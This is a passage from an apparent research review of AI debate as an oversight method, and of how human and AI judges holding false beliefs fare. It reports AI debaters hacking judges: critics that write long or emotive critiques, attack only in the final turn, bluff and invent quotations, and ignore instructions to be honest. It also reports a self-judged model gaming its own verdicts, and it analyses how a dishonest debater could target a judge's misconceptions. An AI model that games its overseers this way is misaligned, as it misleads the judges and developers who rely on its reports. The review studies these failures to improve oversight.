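Training with a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the correct answer. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures. With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the extra two points, because a developer with no answer key wouldn't know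 when to stop training.

These gains depended on restricting the critic. In preliminary runs with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

The reward also overrode the debaters' instructions. One prompt told the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic with a more combative prompt. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, probably because it could win more easily that way. If the judge has a misconception, the false answer may be the easier one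 to win with, and a debater might then learn to ignore an instruction to be honest, just as the solver learned to ignore the instruction to be wrong.

The honest debater, meanwhile, may struggle to convince the judge of the truth. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the correct answers available. It learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have held too firmly to its first assessment. If the second explanation is right, a model can know the right answer and still take a long time to learn what would persuade the judge.

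Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. They used easier competition problems, a Qwen3 model in both debating roles and a small Llama model as the judge. The solver became more accurate over training, and improved more than a solver without a critic. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would agree with the solution at first and attack it only in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

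Wells and colleagues blame the rules more than the models, because the critic earned its reward only by getting solutions rejected and always had the last word. The debates of Carro and colleagues also suggest that speaking order is a problem, since their judge strongly favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings when the debaters took turns. Wells and colleagues used a single random seed and warn against reading much into the rise in accuracy. Kenton and colleagues point out that the two experiments also differ because the Qwen3 model could already solve most of its problems before training.

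The solver kept improving while the judge got worse, probably because training compared several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions but 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn more, so the solver still learns to produce them. But if a misconception leads the judge to accept the true answer 20% of the time and one particular false answer 60% of the time, training favours the false answer, and further training makes the problem worse. These percentages are invented, but they show why good results in mathematics may not carry over to a judge with misconceptions. A critic that pressures the judge into rejecting solutions makes all of them less likely to succeed, whereas a misconception gives one wrong answer an advantage over the right one.

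In mathematics, a judge can also, in principle, correct its own error by working through the disputed step, but it can't work out from first principles whether Concorde carried passengers. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on questions they can't check this way.

Extra turns seem to help weak judges in the tasks that researchers have tried. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then bluffed and made up quotations, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could respond, accuracy came close to the level reached with the normal judge and no extra turn. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) also found that more rounds reduced judge hacking, in their case on programming,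 puzzles and formal proofs. They approximated training the debaters by selecting the best of many attempts. Optimising the critic along with the solver had no measurable benefit in their experiments.

### The cost of a word limit

Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward when it went over. The runs were similar, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers acknowledge that a short limit can also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

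Research on how AI systems persuade people suggests why length matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a position on British policy before and after discussing it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader. Of those who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders, which included champion debaters. The AI systems wrote much longer replies, almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems lost their advantage over debaters who had practised against the AI.

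The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people's opinions moved, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims. People also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were inaccurate. No opponent challenged the claims, and the conversations were about policy opinions, so we can't infer from them how easily an AI system could change a judge's mind about a fact. But they do suggest that an unlimited debater can gain a lot by making many claims, even if the claims aren't true.

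When the judge is mistaken, however, the same limit can hurt the honest debater more. The dishonest debater can deny in a few words that supersonic airliners existed, while the honest debater needs room for several facts. In Kovařík and Carey's model, a tighter limit has the same kind of effect as fewer turns, and the verdict depends more on the judge's prior. A limit that stops a critic from overwhelming the judge with objections could therefore also leave a misconception uncorrected. The training experiments don't measure this trade-off, because none of them compares mistaken judges with other judges under different limits.

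### More convincing, but no more correct

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied training without an opponent. A Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and learned from those verdicts. To keep its accuracy low, Zhou stopped it from reasoning at length before answering. Over training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, so the model had learned more than the quirks of one judge.

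The difference between how often the judge accepts an answer and how often the answer is correct can be written as

gap = (1 − a)f − an,

where a is the model's accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and n is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Since f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. A model that is nearly always right has little room to fool the judge.

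Zhou also tried TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, and found no hacking. But the model answered 89% of the questions correctly before training, so the gap could hardly have exceeded 0.11. The same model was the judge, so the judge evidently didn't share most of the misconceptions in the test. The result is therefore mildly reassuring about judges who know the facts, but it is little evidence about judges who have them wrong.

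Zhou's remedy for the mathematics problems was to have the judge write down its own answer before using the one under review. With a prompt that merely told it to recompute the answer, the judge accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to an answer first, it accepted about 1%. The judge had been able to solve these problems all along, but a plausible answer led it astray. Zhou proves that if the judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, then

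f ≤ 1 − s,

where s is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the other model got wrong. At an accuracy of 0.93, the judge should accept at most 7% of the wrong answers.

But if a judge holds a misconception about the question, s may be close to 0, and the formula allows f to be as high as 1. Such a judge would write down the false answer and then side with whichever debater defends that answer. Zhou saw a mild version of this in an experiment with computer programs. Committing to an answer first helped all the larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

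## Human judges who begin with a false belief

Two research teams have asked people what they believed, shown them an AI debate, and then asked them again. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19, on which many people hold strong views. Carro and colleagues used technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. In both experiments, people were right more often after a debate than before it. Neither team studied only people with firm misconceptions, but many judges started with the wrong answer, and we can work out from the published figures how many of them changed their minds.

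### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues took their claims from CheckCOVID, a collection of claims that experts had labelled true or false by checking each one against scientific articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o screened the claims using criteria that included whether the wrong answer sounded plausible and whether people's existing beliefs might affect their first judgment. The researchers then chose 121 by hand. One is that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Another is that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as people with symptoms.

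The team surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each judge received claims related to the survey questions.

A session took about 11 minutes. The judge first said whether the claim was true and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either one after each round. A mistaken judge could therefore tell the honest debater which step they doubted, which the judges in the supersonic debate couldn't do. The debaters could cite reliable and unreliable web sources, but the judge couldn't read the sources directly. The judge answered again at the end. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy of GPT-4o argued for an answer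 that was correct half the time.

There were 448 sessions of each kind. With debate, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then invited 51 of them back to judge debates, choosing people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges began only slightly more accurate, so they probably didn't know much more about the claims. But they had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments, which makes the comparison between debate and consultancy less reliable. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% is more reliable because the same people gave both answers, although less careful judges might have gained less.

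### Where the 15.2 points come from

The abstract reports an improvement of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptical judges "who initially misjudge claims". These figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy, not accuracy before and after the debate.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Difference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
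| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The difference between debate and consultancy is so large for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them 7.5 points less accurate. For sceptical judges, the difference was 4.7 points, but 2.7 of those existed at the start, and the whole difference could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The 4.7-point figure is also based on all sessions with sceptical judges, including those in which the judge was right from the start.

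Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate evens out the two groups' accuracy, while consultancy favours the sceptics. Their statistical model estimates an effect in that direction, but it isn't significant (p = 0.13). According to its abstract, the conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change. The abstract gives debate's advantage over consultancy as 4–10% across the two subjects, and the 15.2% for the COVID-19 claims only.

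### Sceptics were wrong about as often as everyone else

Before the debates, sceptical judges were right on 62.0% of the claims and mainstream judges on 64.2%, so dividing the judges by outlook does little to separate those who were right from those who were wrong.

This makes sense given the claims. Someone who thinks masks don't work can easily accept the true claim that cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Neither outlook helps much in judging another claim, that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. A sceptical judge may hold several false beliefs about the pandemic but none about the claim under debate.

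Of the 165 debate sessions that began with a wrong answer, 74 (45%) ended with the right one, compared with 79 of 173 (46%) for consultancy. These counts are worked back from the published percentages. On this measure, debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistaken judges.

Debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges who were right to begin with. Debate led them to a wrong answer in 43 of 283 sessions (15%), while consultancy did so in 85 of 275 (31%).

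The consultancy figures combine sessions with an honest consultant and sessions with a dishonest one. Separating them shows what an opponent adds:

| Judge's first answer | What the judge then heard | Sessions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Consultant arguing for the truth | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | Debate | 165 | 45% |
| Wrong | Consultant arguing for the falsehood | 90 | 19% |
| Right | Consultant arguing for the truth | 135 | 90% |
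| Right | Debate | 283 | 85% |
| Right | Consultant arguing for the falsehood | 140 | 49% |

Three in four mistaken judges accepted the truth when they heard only the case for it, but fewer than half did when a dishonest debater argued back. An opponent protects judges who are right, but it also gives mistaken judges reasons not to change their minds. A dishonest debater can therefore achieve a lot by defending what the judge already thinks. This isn't an argument for consultancy, since nobody would know in advance which consultants were honest.

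Rahman and colleagues' figures suggest that judges were quite easy to move, although the paper says they often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them. Judges changed their answer in 60% of the sessions in which the consultant argued against it, compared with 14% when the consultant agreed. When mainstream judges were right and the consultant was wrong, they kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. People who distrust official advice may also be slower to trust an AI consultant, although the experiment didn't test this. Many of the judges can't have held their first answer very firmly, so most of the wrong answers probably weren't misconceptions.

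### Confident mistakes

The judges' confidence ratings help identify which mistakes they held firmly. Rahman and colleagues divided the ratings into three bands and calculated how often judges in each band changed their answer.

| Confidence in the first answer | Wrong judges corrected: debate | Wrong judges corrected: consultancy | Right judges misled: debate | Right judges misled: consultancy |
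|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

Judges who were wrong and strongly confident come closest to having a misconception. Debate corrected a third of them. Consultancy corrected somewhat more, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). The differences in correction at low and moderate confidence could also easily be due to chance. The differences in harmful reversals are statistically significant at all three confidence levels.

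The fall from 61.5% to 33.3% fits the odds model, since a confident judge's odds must shift further before the judge changes sides. But the percentages imply that debate corrected 16 of 26 judges with low confidence and 23 of 69 with strong confidence, so the first figure is rough. The same person could also account for several of these sessions. And people may be most confident about claims they have heard many times, which may also be harder to refute, so the difference in confidence may not explain the whole fall.

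A failed correction can leave a judge more confident in a false belief. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a debate became 9.9 points more confident on average. After consultancy, the increase was 20.0 points.

Across all judges, though, debate made confidence match accuracy more closely. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gives a claim and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate. With consultancy, in which they talked to a single consultant, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, so they would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

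### Unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues wanted to see what happens when prior beliefs are weaker. Their ten subjects were supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs, nuclear fusion, quantum computers, civilian spaceflight, mirror-image molecules, lab-grown embryo models, very fast supercomputers, images of black holes, and planets around other stars. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each of the hundred questions.

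Across five experiments, 507 people each judged a single debate or consultancy. In two of the experiments, the judges then discussed their answers with others. Each judge first picked a general statement, which classed them as grounded or erroneous. They then picked one of two specific answers, rated their confidence in it, read the debate or consultancy, answered an attention-check question, and picked a specific answer again. The specific answers given beforehand show how many judges with a false general belief were also wrong about the question under debate.

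In the main debate experiment, with 92 judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, with 80 judges, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

The appendix gives reversals separately for grounded and erroneous judges. Among erroneous judges who read a debate, 28.9% changed from wrong to right and 4.4% from right to wrong. For grounded judges, the figures were 12.8% and 4.3%. Debate therefore seems to have corrected erroneous judges more than twice as often. But these are percentages of everyone in the group, and far more of the erroneous judges were wrong to begin with. Converting the percentages into numbers of people gives a different picture:

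| Condition and judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong judges corrected | Right judges misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, grounded | 29 of 47 (61.7%) | 33 of 47 (70.2%) | 6 of 18 | 2 of 29 |
| Debate, erroneous | 9 of 45 (20.0%) | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 13 of 36 | 2 of 9 |
| Consultancy, grounded | 29 of 48 (60.4%) | 28 of 48 (58.3%) | 10 of 19 | 11 of 29 |
| Consultancy, erroneous | 12 of 32 (37.5%) | 11 of 32 (34.4%) | 6 of 20 | 7 of 12 |

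Debate corrected about a third of the mistaken judges in both groups. As in the COVID-19 experiment, it was no better at this than consultancy. Debate corrected 19 of 54 mistaken judges, and consultancy corrected 16 of 39. Debate again had the advantage of misleading fewer judges who started out right, 4 of 38 compared with 18 of 41 for consultancy.

The improvement among judges who began with a false belief is less certain than the overall result. Taken alone, 13 corrections against 2 harmful reversals would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.007). But Carro and colleagues ran many tests, each of which could have produced a false positive, and after they adjusted for this, the p-value was 0.163.

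Even if the improvement is real, the dishonest debater would still have won 25 of the 45 debates before erroneous judges. It would have won 14 of the 47 before grounded judges. We can put these rates into the earlier formula for when a lie pays, in place of the invented ones. If a share m of the judges hold the false general belief, the false answer wins with probability

0.556m + 0.298(1 − m),

which is more than half only when m exceeds 0.78. A debater that can't tell the judges apart should therefore usually give the true answer. A debater that can recognise the erroneous judges would win 56% of its debates before them by lying and 44% by telling the truth. With fewer than fifty judges in each group, these numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest a modest reward for targeting a false belief even when the debaters have had no training in how to do it.

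### An uneven start

The judges in the debate experiment started ten points below those in the consultancy experiment, and below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A group that starts below 50% will tend to improve if some of its members just become unsure and guess again. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so guessing again wouldn't have helped it. If we compare only the final scores, debate is ahead by 8.9 points, but with this number of judges the margin of error is about 15 points either way.

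Wavering can't explain all the switching, though. If judges changed their answers without regard to the truth, those who were right would switch about as often as those who were wrong. This happened after consultancy, when 44% of the judges who were right and 41% of those who were wrong switched. After debate, only 11% of the judges who were right switched, compared with 35% of those who were wrong.

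In the two experiments with a discussion, judges also read a debate alone and answered before they talked to anyone, so their results up to that point can be combined with those of the main experiment. Across all 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate than the headline 16 points, because it comes from a larger group that started close to 50%.

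For judges with a false general belief, the larger group is less encouraging:

| Judges who read a debate alone | Wrong judges corrected | Right judges misled |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 24 of 64 (38%) | 14 of 117 (12%) |
| Erroneous | 34 of 103 (33%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |

Grounded judges were about three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, while erroneous judges changed right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. The erroneous judges' accuracy still rose from 28% to 44%, but most of them started out wrong, so switching at similar rates in both directions would produce most of that rise.

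The argument in the supersonic debate suggests a possible reason. Before the debate, a judge who thinks that no such aircraft ever existed may still guess that the United States banned supersonic flights, without noticing the conflict. The dishonest debater then points it out, and the judge resolves it by giving up the true answer. In that case, debate would harm such a judge by making their beliefs more consistent. This is only a hypothesis, since it depends on 11 of 40 people and a comparison that Carro and colleagues didn't plan. They could test it by looking at the explanations of judges who switched, or by rerunning the debates without the argument that links the general belief to the answer.

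### Does the correction carry over?

A judge who changes their mind about American aviation policy may still hold a more general false belief about supersonic aircraft, which the next dishonest debater can use again. To test whether the general belief survives, Carro and colleagues had 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same subject. After the debate about the ban, for example, judges might answer a question about an accident in 2000. The true answer is that the accident involved a commercial flight and disrupted the market, while the false answer is that it involved a test flight and showed that supersonic aircraft weren't feasible.

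Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the second, after it. It rose from 31.3% to 47.9% for erroneous judges and fell from 73.2% to 70.7% for grounded judges. The overall 58.4% isn't significantly better than chance, and the data are compatible with anything from 49% to 67%. The two questions were different, so the second may also have been easier for some judges.

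Carro and colleagues think the benefit does transfer, because judges' final accuracy was nearly the same whether they answered the question they had seen debated or a different one. But the judges who answered a different question could have done anywhere from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so an experiment of this size can't show whether the correction carries over fully or hardly at all. Asking the judges about the general statement again after the debate would have shown directly whether they still believed that nobody had built a supersonic aircraft.

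### Leanings and misconceptions

The judges who began with a false belief didn't hold it very firmly. Their average confidence in the specific answer before the debate was 61 out of 100, and Carro and colleagues had deliberately picked subjects on which people would have weak opinions. Judges who started with lower confidence gained about 4 to 5 points more from debate than the others. This difference was in the same direction as in the COVID-19 experiment, but it wasn't significant.

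The general belief was also only loosely connected to the specific answer. Across the human experiments, the two matched for about 67% of judges, compared with about 50% expected by chance. In the 3D-printing set, for example, the false general statement is that nobody has yet 3D-printed human organs. The specific question is whether the US Army is working on bioprinting to treat injured soldiers or on printing to manufacture more equipment. Someone can believe that printed organs don't exist yet and still think the Army is working on them, so the false belief helps the dishonest debater much less here than in the supersonic debate.

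In the same set, the statement marked as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". A judge who knows the field well might reject this because they take "organ" to mean a complete, working one, and Carro and colleagues would then classify that judge as erroneous. The researchers took their true statements from reliable sources but didn't have experts check the set, so some apparent misconceptions may be disagreements about wording.

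Ignoring verdicts from judges who are unsure may do little about the mistakes that come from a false belief. In the main experiment by Carro and colleagues, erroneous judges finished with an average confidence of 69.6, slightly higher than the 66.2 of grounded judges, even though they were right much less often. Keeping only the verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 did raise accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%, but this was across all the judges, including those in the discussion experiments.

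### Average debates and deliberate attacks

The debaters in both experiments were told to persuade but were not trained to win. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, they also didn't know what the judge believed. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the debaters had no description of the human judges either, although a judge's questions might have revealed something about them.

A dishonest debater trained to exploit false beliefs could choose which falsehood to defend, and would presumably choose one that many people confidently believe. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate corrected 45% of mistaken judges overall but only 33.3% of those who were strongly confident, and the lower figure is more relevant to such a debater. The debater could also try many ways of presenting the same falsehood and keep the one that worked best. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that, because they wrote both answers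 in advance, their results measure how well debate works on average and can't show how it would hold up against the most damaging claims a debater could find.

Training could improve both the honest and the dishonest debater, and it isn't obvious which would gain more. But people can do badly when somebody designs the debate to mislead them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested people on debates manipulated to exploit particular biases. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, and judges who already knew about the bias followed it just as often as those who didn't.

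## AI judges that begin with a false belief

Training by debate requires many verdicts, and people are too slow and expensive to supply them all. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that for work a program can't check, such as creative writing or the design of experiments, developers rely heavily on labels from human experts, ratings from language models, or both. Kenton et al. and Wells et al. both trained their debaters on AI judges' verdicts.

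In one respect, a misconception does more damage in an AI judge than in a person. When one AI model judges every debate, its misconception affects all the verdicts, so even a debater that can't tell judges apart can exploit it.

### Falsehoods from training text

A model can learn a false belief from the many popular errors in its training text. Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA in 2021 to measure how often models repeat these errors. One of its questions is whether sharks can get cancer. They can, and the wrong answers include the popular belief that they can't.

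*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) used these questions in a very short debate in which neither side could reply to the other. One copy of a model received the correct answer and explained it in a neutral tone. Another received a wrong answer and defended it with emotion and complete certainty. A third copy read both in random order, picked one, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The experiment tested five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at ten word limits from 30 to 300 words.

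Besides counting how often the judge picked the wrong answer, Agarwal and Khanna weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence c:

weighted rate = (sum of c over the wrong verdicts) ÷ (sum of c over all verdicts).

The judge's confidence, c, is its own rating as a fraction of 5, multiplied by the probability that the model gave to its choice. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Suppose a judge is wrong on three questions in ten, with a confidence of 0.8 on those three and 0.5 on the others. Its plain error rate is 30%, but weighting by confidence raises it to 41%.

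The judges sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest when each side had 90 to 120 words. With longer answers, Mistral 7B became easier to mislead again, while Phi-4 stayed fairly steady. The judges did comparatively well on some of the questions that TruthfulQA labels as misconceptions. They did worse on science and on questions with easily confused answers, such as one where the correct answer was the football club Real Unión and the false answer was Real Madrid. Some of these groups contained few questions.

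Agarwal and Khanna didn't ask the judge for its own answer first, so it's hard to tell whether the judge's false beliefs or the emotive writing caused the wrong verdicts. The rules also favoured the lie, because only the dishonest side could use persuasive language and the honest side couldn't rebut it.

### Inducing a false belief

Researchers need judges that start with false beliefs to study how debate corrects them, but current models often know the right answer already. Carro and colleagues found that, before any debate, AI judges were right 79.6% of the time on the questions about supersonic aircraft and other technology, compared with 48.5% for people. The researchers therefore gave the AI judges false beliefs.

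The simplest method was to tell the judge in its instructions that it believed one of the two general statements, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and that it should "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions".

With three small open models, they also tried two less direct methods. One was to add a persona, a random combination of traits such as religion, gender and political affiliation. The other, persona capping, changes the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For this, the researchers described twenty characters. Ten would probably hold the true beliefs, such as a physicist, and ten probably wouldn't, such as someone with a lifelong fear of flying. The model answered 50 science questions under three versions of each description. The difference between its average activations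 in these 150 responses and in its ordinary responses gives a direction v. While the model judges a debate, the method adjusts its activations h at eight successive layers:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations point towards the character. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ; otherwise, nothing changes. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the term's values for the character.

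Capping alone did little to induce false beliefs. Before the debate, Llama 3.1 8B gave the false answer 34% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 37% of the time, compared with 26% and 32% without any intervention. This isn't very surprising, since a fear of flying is different from a belief about Concorde. In Gemma 3 4B, capping seems to have damaged the model's knowledge, because accuracy fell from 72% to between 59% and 66% even when the researchers aimed for a true belief. Stating the belief in the instructions worked much better. Across the three models, answers matched the intended belief 76% of the time with instructions alone and 58% with capping alone. Combining all three methods raised the figure to 79%, which isn't a statistically significant improvement on instructions alone.

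### Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge

When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and its instructions contained the false belief, debate and consultancy had opposite effects. The counts below are converted from the published percentages.

| Induced belief | Protocol | Accuracy, before and after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 12 of 17 | 8 of 181 |
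| True | Consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 7 of 16 | 41 of 184 |
| False | Debate | 13.1% → 8.1% | 13 of 172 | 23 of 26 |
| False | Consultancy | 11.0% → 21.0% | 36 of 178 | 16 of 22 |

The fall from 13.1% to 8.1% could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but other evidence suggests that debate made these erroneous judges less accurate. When Carro and colleagues followed the debate with a different question on the same subject, accuracy among erroneous judges was 5.6%, down from 14.7% on the first question (p = 0.032, without adjusting for the number of tests). In all seven of their experiments with panels of AI judges, the erroneous judges also became less accurate after reading the debate, before they heard from each other.

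Consultancy looks better for erroneous judges, probably because Claude tended to defer to the consultant. A judge that always agrees with the consultant scores 50%. Both groups moved towards that score, which raised the erroneous judges' scores and lowered the grounded judges' scores by 17 points.

The comparison between consultancy and debate is also imperfect, because the judge could ask questions only in consultancy, and its final prompt in debate repeated the answer it had given beforehand. This reminder might make a judge more reluctant to change its mind, although erroneous judges still abandoned 23 of their 26 right answers.

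Those 23 reversals may have happened because the judge learned from the debate which answer fitted its general belief. The people with false beliefs may have done the same, but they abandoned only 11 of 40 right answers.

### Other large models

The results vary a good deal between models. The table compares the same five models with no induced belief and with a false one.

| Judge | No induced belief: accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | False belief: accuracy | Wrong answers corrected |
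|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 13.1% → 8.1% | 13 of 172 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 16.7% → 5.6% | 6 of 165 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 17.7% → 26.8% | 42 of 163 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 6.1% → 7.6% | 12 of 186 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 3.5% → 20.2% | 40 of 191 |

Inducing a false belief changed the effect of debate most for GPT-5.2. When the researchers did not induce a belief, it was the only judge that debate made significantly more accurate (p = 0.044). When its instructions contained a false belief, debate cut its accuracy to a third of what it had been. By contrast, debate made no real difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro without an induced belief, but corrected about a fifth of its wrong answers when it had a false one. Even so, the dishonest debater won four out of five debates before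 Gemini.

Across the five models, debate corrected 42 of 115 wrong answers (37%) when the judges had no induced belief, and 113 of 877 (13%) when they had a false one. The 37% rate is close to that in the human experiments, where debate corrected about a third of mistaken people. It is a rough figure because the judges saw each debate twice, with the arguments in different orders, and several models probably got the same difficult questions wrong. But it suggests that AI judges aren't generally harder to correct than people. Much of the drop to 13% seems to come from the instructions that gave the judges a false belief.

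False beliefs also distort the judge's confidence. In the panel experiments, judges were 4 to 13 points more confident after the debate in answers that agreed with the induced belief than in answers that didn't. Judges with a false belief were therefore usually less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. A developer who discarded their unsure verdicts would lose a larger share of the correct verdicts than of the incorrect ones.

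### Small models and the order of the arguments

Debate didn't significantly improve the accuracy of any of the three small models. With no induced belief, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma, from 74.4% to 62.8% for Llama, and from 68.2% to 58.6% for Qwen, although the falls for Llama and Qwen could be due to chance.

Much of the loss came from judges favoring the argument that appeared first. With no induced belief, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such preference.

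Higher accuracy after debate does not by itself show that debate corrected a judge's false belief. With the belief in their instructions, Llama's accuracy rose from 25.2% to 32.5% and Gemma's from 11.3% to 17.5%, but both models gained only when the true argument came first. A judge that always picked the first argument would score 50% over the two orders, so a judge that starts far below 50% can improve without weighing the evidence.

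Reading the debate seems to have moved Qwen further towards the falsehood. With the false belief in its instructions, its accuracy fell from 44.7% to 13.5%. When Carro and colleagues combined the instructions with a persona and capping, its accuracy fell from 30.7% to 4.1%, it corrected none of its wrong answers, and its average confidence rose from 93 to 98.

### Judges with human personas

The AI judges in Rahman and colleagues' study did much better. The researchers gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, including the sceptics, and had it judge debates between other copies of GPT-4o. In one condition, the debaters also read the description of the judge.

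| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona, known to the debaters | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

The first two rows are relevant to whether debaters should have information about the judge. Giving them a description of the judge did no visible harm here, but the honest and dishonest debaters had the same description, and neither had been trained to exploit it. The dishonest debater also couldn't choose a falsehood to suit the judge, because the claim under debate determined which answer it had to defend.

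Rahman and colleagues take the high accuracy of the persona judges as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI systems. That may be right, but the figures are weak evidence about whether debate corrects false beliefs. They are averages over mainstream and sceptical personas and cover accuracy only after the debate, so we can't tell from them how many judges started out wrong. GPT-4o was also 7 to 9 points more accurate with a persona than without one, whereas we might expect it to be less accurate if the personas had given it the misconceptions of real people.

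The personas didn't make GPT-4o's verdicts on the debates more like people's, either. It agreed with the human judge's verdict on the same debate 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims. The persona judges agreed with the human judges only slightly more often than that, so they probably shared few of the people's specific mistakes. In consultancy, personas did raise agreement, from 52.2% to 64.7%.

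Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B judge claims about climate change to see whether their findings held on another subject. Both models became more accurate after a consultant argued for the truth and much less accurate after one argued for a falsehood. Debate gave steadier results, though GPT-4o's depended partly on whether the honest debater spoke first. These judges had no personas or induced beliefs, so the experiment tests debate on a second controversial subject more than it tests mistaken judges.

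### Why the two studies differ

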